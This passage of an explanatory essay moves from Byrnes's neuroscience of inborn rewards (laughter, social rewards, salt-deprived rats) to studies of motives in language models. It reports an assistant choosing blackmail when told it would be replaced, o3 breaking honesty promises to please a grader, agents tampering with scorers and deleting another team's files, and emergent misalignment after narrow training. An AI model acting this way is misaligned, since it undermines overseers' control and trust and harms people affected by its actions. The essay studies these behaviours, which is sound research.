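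The first reaction still needs an inborn trigger, but the trigger can be crude. Goslings follow whatever conspicuous object they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching, which is usually their mother but can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a simple visual detector trains a "mother" predictor during those hours. The predictor then stops learning, which leaves the gosling with a precise, learned detector whose output goes to a fixed place in the steering subsystem. Byrnes finds this plausible but says he hasn't studied imprinting research closely enough to know whether it is correct.

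### Laughter

Byrnes works out one inborn reaction in more detail in *A Theory of Laughter*. He accepts an old theory that laughter began as a signal of play, like the bow a dog makes before a chase. Play-fighting lets young animals practise for dangerous situations, and the signal makes it less likely that a practice fight will become a real one. Byrnes proposes that neurons in the hypothalamus or brainstem trigger laughter when two conditions hold at once:

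- there is some evidence of high stakes, such as the signals that raise the heart rate;
- there is stronger evidence that the situation is safe.

A child tickled by a trusted friend meets both conditions. Without the surprise of the touch, the child would have nothing to laugh at, and a child who was truly frightened would scream instead.

Understanding a joke requires learned concepts. The cortex interprets the words, and the Thought Assessors pass on what each interpretation predicts. One interpretation might be alarming and the next harmless. Thoughts can change several times a second, but bodily arousal takes a second or two to fade, so the arousal overlaps with the signal that the new interpretation is harmless, and the listener laughs. An overview of Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk describes the same process over a lifetime. Babies laugh at tickling and peekaboo, and the Thought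 Assessors gradually extend laughter to more abstract threats, such as social discomfort.

Some evidence from rats fits the theory. Rats chirp at about 50 kHz when they play or when people tickle them, and *"Laughing" rats and the evolutionary antecedents of human joy?* (2003) argues that these chirps may be related to human laughter. Rats whose cortex has been removed still play much as other rats do, which suggests that the basic circuits for play lie outside it. Smithsonian Magazine's *Tickling Rats Reveals a Brain Region Linked to Laughter and Play* reports that researchers have since identified a region largely responsible for both the chirping and the play.

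Asterisk says that researchers have found the circuits that detect when an animal should laugh. Byrnes, however, thinks that the known region helps to produce laughter, but that nobody has yet studied the neurons that would check for danger and safety. Destroying one candidate area in the hypothalamus reduced rats' laughter more than tenfold. But that area seems to control defensive behaviour, and the operation might have damaged neighbouring cells.

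The theory is also hard to refute. It once had a third condition, that the brain has evidence of a social situation. Byrnes dropped this condition in 2024 because, combined with his account of autism, it implied that autistic people never laugh. In the comments on *A Theory of Laughter*, a reader pointed out that new lovers giggle when nothing threatens them, and Byrnes replied that being in love is exciting enough to meet the first condition. If any excitement is enough, few cases of laughter could contradict the theory. Byrnes says it would be fair to accuse him of special pleading.

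### Rewards that depend on other people

Social rewards pose a further problem, because the steering subsystem has to respond to what someone else feels. Byrnes's solution relies on the overlap between concepts such as "my stomach is getting punched" and "his stomach is getting punched", which activate some of the same neurons. A Thought Assessor that has learned to predict a cringe from the first will therefore respond weakly and briefly to the second, giving the steering subsystem a signal about another person's feelings. Inborn circuits could then use that signal to produce sympathy, envy or pleasure at a rival's pain.

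The overlap might not last, though. Suppose the predictor has one input for a punch, one for "me" and one for "him". After learning only from punches to oneself, its weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so it responds to a punch to someone else with a strength of 0.5. If seeing that punch triggers no inborn reaction, the response is an error, and further training moves the weights to 1/3, 2/3 and −1/3. The predictor then still responds to a punch to oneself with a strength of 1, but no longer responds to a punch to the other person.

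Resemblance alone would therefore not produce lasting sympathy. *Social drives 1* makes the same point about desires, which disappear if they don't match a persistent pattern in the reward. The essay illustrates the solution with a spider. If the inborn penalty applied only to a visible spider, a person could learn to feel better by closing their eyes. To avoid this, the prediction that a spider is nearby has to feed into the circuits that produce the penalty, so that the belief itself is unpleasant. In the same way, a person can feel distress about a friend suffering in another country.

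Byrnes thinks that a single circuit produces four kinds of social reward, depending on whether another person seems to be a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: pleasure when friends are happy, displeasure when they suffer | Approval Reward: pleasure at being liked or admired |
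| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: pleasure when enemies suffer | Provocation Reward: a motive to pick fights |

If this is right, the same circuit produces both compassion and spite, and a change in who counts as a friend can turn one into the other. Byrnes finds it elegant that one circuit could explain so much, but says there could just as well have been two, three or seven.

The theory doesn't yet explain all social behaviour. In a discussion of *Social drives 2*, a reader argued that Approval Reward could keep people enforcing a social norm but couldn't explain how they began enforcing it, especially when breaking the norm harms nobody, as with unfashionable clothes. Byrnes responded with a two-step account in which the pattern first arises from non-social causes.

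His preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) connects the theory to known parts of the brain. The proposed mechanism involves simple visual detectors in the superior colliculus, learned prediction in the amygdala, and brainstem signals that direct attention and change how fast other regions learn. Changes in learning speed could help preserve sympathy, because a predictor that learned little while a person watched someone else get punched would keep its response. Byrnes describes the whole proposal as a sketch.

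### The reward-prediction error

Temporal-difference learning deals with delayed rewards by giving each situation a value, which estimates the reward still to come. When one situation leads to another, the learner computes a **reward-prediction error**:

error = reward + γ × value of new situation − value of old situation

new value of old situation = old value + learning rate × error

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a child hears a knock, valued at 0.2, and then sees a friend at the door, valued at 0.5, but has received no reward yet. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of the knock rises from 0.2 to 0.225. If the knock had already been worth 0.45, the error would have been zero and the child would have learned nothing. If nobody had been at the door, the error would have been −0.2.

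As Asterisk recounts, the responses of some dopamine neurons closely parallel this error. This is among the best evidence that brains and machines share a method of reinforcement learning. Byrnes's model includes something similar. In *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, he connects a short-term predictor and inborn circuits in a loop, so that the predictor can predict events such as a meal in the next ten minutes.

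In the loop, the steering subsystem can either accept the valence predictor's output as correct or override it with a value of its own. An experiment with rats suggests why a brain would need to be able to override the prediction.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge, at the University of Michigan, raised rats that had never been short of salt. Whenever a particular lever appeared, a device sprayed the rats with extremely salty water, and they learned to dislike the lever. The researchers then deprived the rats of salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats went eagerly towards it, before they had tasted any salt while deprived.

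The formula above can't explain this if the lever has a single stored value. Suppose that value is −0.8, and that salt is now worth +1 to the rat. Deprivation alone doesn't change the stored value. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first taste raises it only to −0.62, and it doesn't become positive until the sixth. The ability to plan doesn't explain the result either, because the rats could foresee the salt, but nothing in their experience had taught them that they would now enjoy it.

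In Byrnes's explanation, the valence predictor still gives the lever a bad score, while another predictor predicts the taste of salt. Inborn circuits detect when the body lacks salt, and if a salty taste is also predicted, they override the bad score.

Experiments on incentive learning seem to show the opposite. After their needs change, animals often have to try a food before they will work harder to get it. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) tries to explain both results within Byrnes's model. Together, the results suggest that a change in the body's needs can immediately alter the appeal of some learned cues, but not of every learned action.

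### Evidence for many teaching signals

Textbook temporal-difference learning has only one reward. Asterisk describes several findings that suggest brains use many more teaching signals, which can depend on what an animal has learned.

Young songbirds memorise an older bird's song and then practise it thousands of times. Their dopamine neurons signal whether each note was closer to the remembered song or further from it. The signal is strong when a bird practises alone, but the same circuits suppress it when the bird sings to a potential mate. So a reward signal can depend on a comparison with a memory, and the brain can turn that comparison off.

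Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron. Each kind sends signals to a different compartment of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. These neurons respond to combinations of the fly's internal state and, to some extent, external events. A fly can therefore learn several things at once from different signals.

A 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if those regions contained many specialised circuits and the cortex mostly repeated a general one. Other researchers have found circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and motivate mice to seek company, as well as circuits that help control mating.

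None of these findings tests the whole theory, and Byrnes's interpretation goes beyond each of them.

| Evidence | Byrnes's conjecture, or an extension of it |
|---|---|
| Salt-deprived rats | Inborn circuits overrule a learned valence by using a separate prediction of taste |
| Songbird dopamine | Something like a Thought Assessor judges how well the song matches |
| Fly dopamine neurons | Mammals have hundreds or thousands of separately trained predictors |
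| Mouse cell types | Many of these cells implement inborn drives, including the drives behind human kindness |

The evidence from cell types is probably the weakest of the four. The hypothalamus and brainstem also control hormones, temperature and breathing, and these jobs might need many kinds of cell even if social rewards were simple. The evidence from mouse circuits for loneliness is more relevant, but an animal can want company without caring about its companion.

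### Can genes reach a person's values?

Alex Turner, who proposed shard theory with Quintin Pope, argued in 2022 that the genome can't specify human values directly. Genes are fixed before a person learns anything, and learned concepts form in different neurons in different people. Genes therefore can't, he reasoned, contain an instruction that connects the neurons for "honesty" to a desire to be honest. They can specify simpler things, such as a reward for sugar, and values then develop through learning.

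Twin studies provide an obvious objection. **Heritability** is the share of the differences between people in a population that is due to genetic differences. Identical twins share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. A rough estimate is

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

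If identical twins have a correlation of 0.6 on some trait and fraternal twins 0.35, the trait's heritability is about 0.5. Twin studies have found substantial heritability for personality and even for political attitudes. If genes can influence a person's politics, it seems strange to call values inaccessible to them.

Genes can influence values without referring to them. Suppose the learner that helps with probability 0.5 has an inborn circuit that rewards it for relieving someone's distress. The reward has a strength of 2 in one pair of identical twins and 0.5 in another. With a learning rate of 0.1, a first unwatched rescue raises *s* by 0.1 in the first pair and by 0.025 in the second. Over a childhood, the first pair would become more sympathetic, no matter where in each twin's brain the concept of distress formed. An inherited difference in learning rate would have the same effect.

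Byrnes thinks the craving for admiration looks more like an inborn drive than a learned strategy. People differ greatly in how much they crave admiration, much as they differ in sensitivity to pain or hunger, and some psychopaths seem not to crave it at all. This evidence is indirect, and genes can also act through the environment, for example when a sociable child seeks out company and learns from it.

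Heritability can't show how genes produce these effects, because it measures differences between people, not how a trait develops. Either a direct connection to a concept or a stronger reward could produce the same twin correlations. The evidence is therefore compatible with the reply but gives it little support. The reply also weakens the original claim, because if inborn reactions and Thought Assessors can reliably attach a reward to "friend", then genes do reach that concept, though only through learning.

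### What simulated evolution changed

Genes might also influence learning by giving the brain a better starting point. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Pan Vazquez, 2025) tested this idea in small networks. The study treated each network's starting weights as its genes. In every generation, copies with slightly different weights were trained by gradient descent, and those that performed best after training became parents. The next generation inherited the parents' weights from before training, so nothing a parent had learned passed directly to its offspring. This procedure selects for the ability to learn a task, rather than the ability to do it before training.

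One task was to learn the properties of plants and animals, similar to Cao and colleagues' task with oaks, pines and salmon. Even after 4,000 generations, the evolved networks were no better at it before training than unevolved ones, but they learned much faster. An unevolved network needed 1,597 passes through the data on average, while a network from the last generation needed 148.

Evolution also changed the order of learning. Ordinary networks again learned broad distinctions before narrow ones, but the most evolved networks learned distinctions at every level at about the same time. A network's starting weights can therefore change how it learns, even if the learning rule is the same and tests before training show no benefit.

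In another test, the networks had to balance a pole on a moving platform for up to 1,000 time steps. Networks trained in the ordinary way reached the maximum. Before training, the evolved networks managed about 5 steps, roughly the same as ordinary untrained networks. But when the researchers gave them random positions of the pole and platform, their choices between left and right matched those of fully trained networks more often than chance. The evolved networks seemed to have inherited part of a strategy, but not enough of it to keep the pole upright.

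These results show what evolution can do, but they shouldn't be read as a model of what it did to people. The networks evolved on the same task they later learned, so the experiment doesn't show that evolution made them better learners in general. They also inherited exact weights, whereas Midler and Pan Vazquez note that genes don't encode the strengths of individual synapses, and suggest thinking of each connection as a coarse link between parts of the brain. The evolved networks also lost the broad-to-narrow order of learning, which made them less like children in that respect.

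The experiment measured skill and knowledge, not motives, but the same mechanism could affect motives. The learner that started with *s* at 8 and *p* at 0 ended up mostly sympathetic without any difference in reward. If evolution gave human brains a similar head start, copying their rewards wouldn't be enough to reproduce human kindness. A head start like this is less likely on Byrnes's view that the learning subsystem starts without useful content.

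### Rewards compared with learning rules

Asterisk divides modern AI research into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that researchers have largely mastered the first two but barely explored the third. This suggests that the brain's most distinctive contribution to motives may be its reward signals, more than its learning rule.

Differences between people support this view, as does the comparison between people and squirrels. Byrnes describes high-functioning sociopaths as people who understand the world, themselves and language but seem to lack some of the usual social instincts. If their brains use the same learning rule as everyone else's, that rule isn't enough to produce kindness. This evidence is weak because it relies partly on Byrnes knowing a few such people, and their brains may differ in other ways.

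Inborn rewards also provide information that an outside teacher can't. A parent can praise only the good deeds that somebody sees or reports. An inborn Sympathy Reward also operates in the empty street, so it rewards the unwatched rescues that the two-weight network lacked. This holds whether the brain learns by backpropagation, prospective configuration or something else. Approval Reward complicates this, since an imagined audience can also trigger it.

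However, the reward and the learner may be hard to separate. Byrnes's social rewards depend on predictors that respond to thoughts, send their outputs to fixed places, and keep learning throughout life. A network without these predictors couldn't receive the same rewards, even if somebody wrote down the inborn circuits exactly. Researchers could test how much the reward and the learner each matter by training small agents with several learning rules and several reward functions, including one that responds to another agent's distress when nobody is watching. If changing the reward altered the agents' later choices much more than changing the learning rule did, that would support Asterisk's argument.

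## Human-like motivations in language models

People wrote most of the text that language models learn from, and people have innate reward circuits that produce motives such as the desire to relieve distress. By learning to predict this text, a model could acquire some of these motives, even though it has no hypothalamus or innate reward circuits.

### Learning characters from text

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of a language model's training. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is

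loss = −log(probability assigned to the token that came next)

Suppose that halfway through a novel, a character called Maria sees a child fall over in an empty street. The next sentence depends on what Maria is like, and earlier chapters contain clues. A model that uses those clues predicts the text better, so gradient descent strengthens whichever parts of the model represent Maria's character and connect it to her behaviour.

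Suppose that a kind character would stop with probability 0.9 and an approval-driven one with probability 0.1, and that the two are equally likely given the clues so far. If Maria stops, the odds that she is kind become 9 to 1. The model should then assign a probability of 0.82 to her helping in the next empty street, up from 0.5.

A language model's training data probably includes thousands of descriptions of unwatched rescues, often with the rescuer's thoughts written out, whereas the two-weight network's original training included none. These cases distinguish sympathy from approval-seeking, although people may write about heroism more often than they act heroically. The same data also teaches the model to represent flatterers and murderers.

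Later training has to select among these characters. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* treats motivations as high-level features that a model uses to simulate personas. It argues that exploration matters because reward can only act on motivations that influence the model's attempts. For example, if sympathy never influences how the model attempts a task, reward on that task can't strengthen it.

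Selection can also leave the earlier ambiguity unresolved. Suppose pretraining favours the kind character by 4 to 1, and developers then train the model on rescues that someone is watching. Both characters help when they are watched, so the odds stay at 4 to 1 however many examples the model sees. When the street is empty, the model helps 74% of the time.

If the training data also includes five flattering replies, each twice as likely to come from the approval-driven character, the odds become 8 to 1 in favour of that character. The probability of helping in the empty street falls to 19%, even though none of the five replies concerned a rescue. Gradient descent doesn't follow this Bayesian arithmetic exactly, and a model can play different characters in different contexts, but the example shows how training on one kind of behaviour could change another.

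### Traits, emotions and preferences inside the network

If a model represents characters, researchers should be able to find traits in its internal activity. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues looked for three: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They prompted a model to show a trait and then to avoid it, and recorded its activity each time:

trait vector = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

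They then added a multiple of this vector to the activity of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small open models, while the models wrote. This strengthened the trait, so the vector can cause it. The researchers also trained models on various flawed datasets and measured how far each model's activity had moved along the vector. This movement correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly the model showed the trait. That result is only correlational, but adding the vector during training reduced how much of the trait the model acquired, apparently because the vector already supplied it.

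Steering shows that a direction can produce a behaviour, but not that it usually does. In the maze network, adding a vector for the top-right corner attracted the mouse to that corner, but subtracting the vector didn't weaken the mouse's usual attraction to it.

Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) used a similar method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and extracted a vector for each emotion. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and could blackmail the person responsible. It chose blackmail in 22% of runs. Strengthening the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and also increased cheating on coding tasks that the model couldn't solve honestly. Strengthening the "calm" vector made blackmail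 rarer.

This is causal evidence that emotion-like representations affect behaviour, and the effects resemble those of human desperation. It isn't evidence that the model feels anything, because a model that has learned how desperate people act could produce the same effects just by applying that knowledge to the character it is playing.

The evidence on preferences is weaker. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked many models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted each outcome with an average value μ and a spread σ. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

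P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 92% of the time. Larger models fitted this formula better and had fewer circular preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

A good fit means that a list of values summarises the choices compactly, but it doesn't show that anything inside the model computes those values and acts on them. The researchers could also read the values from the models' internal activity, but this evidence is correlational too. Anthropic's emotion study tested for a causal effect. Steering the model with emotion vectors while it read about an activity changed how much it preferred that activity.

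### How narrow training shifts a whole character

The flattery example has a real counterpart. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no warning to the user. They asked the trained model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including praise for Nazis and proposals to enslave humanity, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

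Two comparison copies of the model stayed aligned. One was trained on secure code, and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class. The second copy was trained on nearly the same code as the misaligned model, but its training text didn't suggest that whoever wrote the code was malicious. We would expect this result if training changes which character the model plays.

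In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found more direct evidence by breaking GPT-4o's activity into thousands of separate features and comparing them before and after such training. One "toxic persona" feature, which was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters, had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

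Whether a model shows the effect depends on its training data, not just its size. Training on insecure code consistently misaligned only two of the 12 open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, both very large. However, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect in much smaller models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about sport. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared across the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, even in a model with only 0.5 billion weights. Small models may connect bad medical advice with a bad character more easily than they do insecure code.

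### Text about AI

If models learn what characters are like from text, they may learn what AIs are like in the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varying how much of the text described AIs behaving well or badly. More documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while more documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate from 45% to 9%. Because the researchers controlled the text, these results show that the documents caused the changes in behaviour.

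The differences shrank after the models were further trained as assistants, but they did not disappear. In OpenAI's study of alignment midtraining, the effects tended to vanish after reasoning training. The two results are compatible if the amount of later training affects how much persists. Neither shows how much of a character learned from text early in training would survive the long reinforcement learning that leading models now receive.

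### Imitation, reinforcement and evolution

A developer can train the same pretrained model in several ways. **Supervised fine-tuning** raises the probability of answers that a person or another model has written. **On-policy reinforcement learning** has the model write its own answers and strengthens those that score well. **Evolution strategies** skip backpropagation altogether. They make many copies of the model with random changes to the weights, score each copy, and compute

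new weights = old weights + step size × average of (copy's score × copy's random change)

where the scores are measured from their average.

Suppose a model answers a question in a frank style 60% of the time, a flattering style 39.9% and a sarcastic style 0.1%, and all three styles get the answer right. Reinforcement learning that scores only correctness would not, on average, change these percentages. Supervised fine-tuning on sarcastic answers would make the model sarcastic, because it trains the model to copy every feature of the examples, including those nobody meant to teach.

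*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using a Qwen model with 3 billion weights. When both methods had taught the model a new task equally well, reinforcement learning had preserved more of its earlier abilities. The further the model's answers on the new task moved from its original ones, the more of those abilities it lost. If training erodes character in the same way, reinforcement learning should usually preserve more of the character the model acquired in pretraining, unless the reward favours a different one. Reinforcement learning can still cause misalignment if the reward is bad. Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by rewarding a reasoning model for incorrect answers.

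Evolution strategies differ from gradient descent in directions that don't affect the score. In the two-weight network trained only on watched rescues, gradient descent preserves the gap between *s* and *p*, while an evolution strategy preserves it only on average. With a limited number of copies, each step changes the gap slightly at random, so two runs could drift towards different motives while both fit the data.

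The evidence from real models is mixed. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues trained models with up to 8 billion weights using only 30 changed copies per step. When they rewarded short answers, reinforcement learning sometimes produced short nonsense, but the evolution strategy did not. Its results also varied less between runs. But *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that the method changed the weights much more than reinforcement learning and made the model lose more of its earlier abilities. Random drift along directions that don't affect the score would help explain that loss.

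These comparisons show that the algorithm affects what a model retains and which loopholes it finds. They don't test whether equally skilled behaviour has different motives under different algorithms, so they can't show which algorithm would favour sympathy.

### Do models pursue the grader's approval?

For reinforcement learning, Højmark and colleagues directly measured one motive, **reward-seeking**. A reward-seeking model represents whatever scores its answers and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. An agent that runs right because doing so earned reward isn't a reward-seeker in this sense, since it needs no idea of reward. Reward-seeking is the closest a language model comes to the approval-driven learner, although when the grader is a program that runs code tests, it has no feelings for the model to care about.

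*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a way to make a model believe that its grader and another party want different things. The researchers wrote fictional worlds in which, for example, OpenAI's code grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones. For each party's preference, another model generated about 4,600 documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The researchers trained one copy of the model under study on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents never describe how AIs respond, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.

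The researchers could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt instead, but models sometimes recognise such a prompt as a test. One model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward this.

The measure is the gap between the two copies:

gap = logit(rate when the grader prefers the behaviour) − logit(rate when the other party does)

where logit(*r*) = log(*r* / (1 − *r*)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logit makes changes near 0% and 100% count for more, since a habit that is already almost universal has little room to grow.

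To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. An earlier version of the method, which described only one party's preference, had failed this check.

The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. In one task, the model promised a supervisor that it would be honest and then found it could finish the job only by breaking that promise.

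| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions were also more likely to side with the grader over users or leadership. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, behaviour changed much less. This makes it unlikely that the later versions simply responded more to every belief.

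The experiment is strong evidence that the belief caused the behaviour, because the behaviour changed when the researchers changed the belief. However, it covers mostly coding tasks, and a model could seek reward there but behave differently in conversation. It also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal, the distinction Batson and Shaw drew for people. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that a model might have a similar motive instead of caring about reward on the current task, and argues that some of these alternative motives are at least as plausible.

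In a first attempt to find the same trend in another model, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. It differs from o3 in many ways, so this doesn't refute the original result, but it counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning on checkable tasks produces reward-seeking.

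According to the same paper by Højmark's team, Anthropic also found that Claude Fable 5 represents environments that are easy to cheat in differently from those that are hard to cheat in, and this distinction grew during training. Steering against the model's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. That representation is a good candidate for part of a motivation circuit because it both tracks the grader and influences what the model does.

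### Which traits reinforcement learning selects

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a general explanation of why reward-seeking would grow during training. Training selects an internal pattern to the extent that the pattern causes behaviour that leads to its own selection, and some patterns are more likely than others to begin with. Betley, the lead researcher on emergent misalignment, argues in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026) that such patterns would be a better vocabulary for describing language models than the current one, because they correspond to what training changes.

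Evolutionary biologists have a formula for the first part. Suppose a share *p* of a model's answers show some trait, and an update raises the probability of each answer in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. Then

change in *p* = η × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

where η is the strength of the update. If 10% of answers mention the grader, and these earn 0.8 on average while the rest earn 0.6, an update with η = 0.5 raises the share to 10.9%. A common trait with a small advantage can gain more than a rare one with a large advantage.

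In real networks, however, an update to one answer changes many others, so a trait can spread in tasks where it earns no reward, as the malicious persona did after training on code. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the different training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and reports tests of it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

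A toy calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a model trains in *N* environments. Each has its own trick that works nowhere else, while working out what the grader checks succeeds everywhere. Any success earns 1 and failure earns 0. For a policy gradient with one adjustable strength per strategy, each visit to an environment changes the strength of a strategy by

learning rate × probability of the strategy × probability of failure

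Let the odds of a strategy be its probability divided by the probability of failure. A trick starts with odds of 0.1 (inverse odds of 10), and grader-tracking with odds of 0.001 (inverse odds of 1,000). A strategy takes over as its inverse odds approach zero. Training reinforces each trick only in its own environment but reinforces grader-tracking in all *N*, so the inverse odds of grader-tracking fall *N* times as fast.

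| Environments | Inverse odds of a trick at the end | Inverse odds of grader-tracking at the end | Strategy that takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Close to 0 | 900 | Tricks |
| 1,000 | 9 | Close to 0 | Grader-tracking |

The switch comes at 100 environments because grader-tracking started out 100 times less likely. If it had started out 1,000 times less likely, the switch would come at 1,000. The boundary is a straight line on a log-log plot, and *Physics of RL* finds a nearly straight one in its own toy model of reward-seeking. With a fixed number of training steps, adding environments leaves fewer steps for each trick but doesn't reduce the steps that strengthen grader-tracking.

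In CoinRun, more varied levels broke the correlation between reward and a proxy, but variety can't separate reward from the grader's approval, because the grader supplies the reward in every environment. The developers would have to improve the grader so that its approval more often matches how well the job was done.

The same pressure should also favour an honest or helpful strategy if it is rewarded everywhere. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) tried to use this by rewarding models for traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations from health, science and education. The models improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside those areas, and kept the gains under adversarial pressure from users.

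*Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated the experiment with open data. After a hundred training steps, each with 512 answers, GPT-OSS-20B improved in areas outside the training set and better resisted prompts that asked it to play a bad character. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data weren't good enough for those models, or that newer models had less room to improve.

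These results show that reward can strengthen kind and honest behaviour well beyond the training examples, but not that the models acquired the corresponding motives. A model that had learned what graders look for when they assess character might also improve on every benchmark. The contrastive test would be a natural next step for distinguishing these explanations.

Chance can also matter, even when the starting model and prompts are the same. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B for 600 steps on questions about itself and on moral dilemmas, with the model choosing its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. The sixty runs used different random seeds, and half used a different wording when asking for the reward. The resulting models had very different characters. Some claimed human-like feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China,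 and another awarded its answers "a full Band 10/10".

Letting a model reward itself probably amplifies chance differences between runs. If a model happens to produce a few blissful answers and rates them highly, training makes such answers more common, which gives the model more chances to reward them. An outside grader with fixed standards would prevent some of this. Zhong calls the study a toy project and notes that many of the trained models answered yes to almost any question, which makes their claims about feelings hard to interpret.

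### Cheating from 0.8% to 62.8%

Finished models also differ greatly in how often they cheat, a behaviour that reward-seeking could produce. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, scored as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using.

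The cheating test covers 20 models. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash below also appear in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
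| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is almost eighty times the lowest. All these models learned from large amounts of human text by some form of gradient descent, so those two shared features can't by themselves explain the difference. The company can't explain it by itself either, because the rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

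A cheating rate measures behaviour, and several motives could produce the same rate. The agent that deleted the files might have been seeking a high score, or been careless about other people's work. A model might also cheat because it lacks the skill to finish a task honestly. Monitors can also miss cases of cheating. The UK AISI, a British government body that tests AI models, uses another language model as the monitor in its own evaluations, so it treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

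Cheating rates also depend heavily on the situation. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% with ordinary instructions to 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure. However, four models cheated more when told not to cheat.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments that varied what agents saw of each other's work, using 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. After seeing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those agents still cheated, compared with 32% of agents who had earlier seen only an empty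 record.

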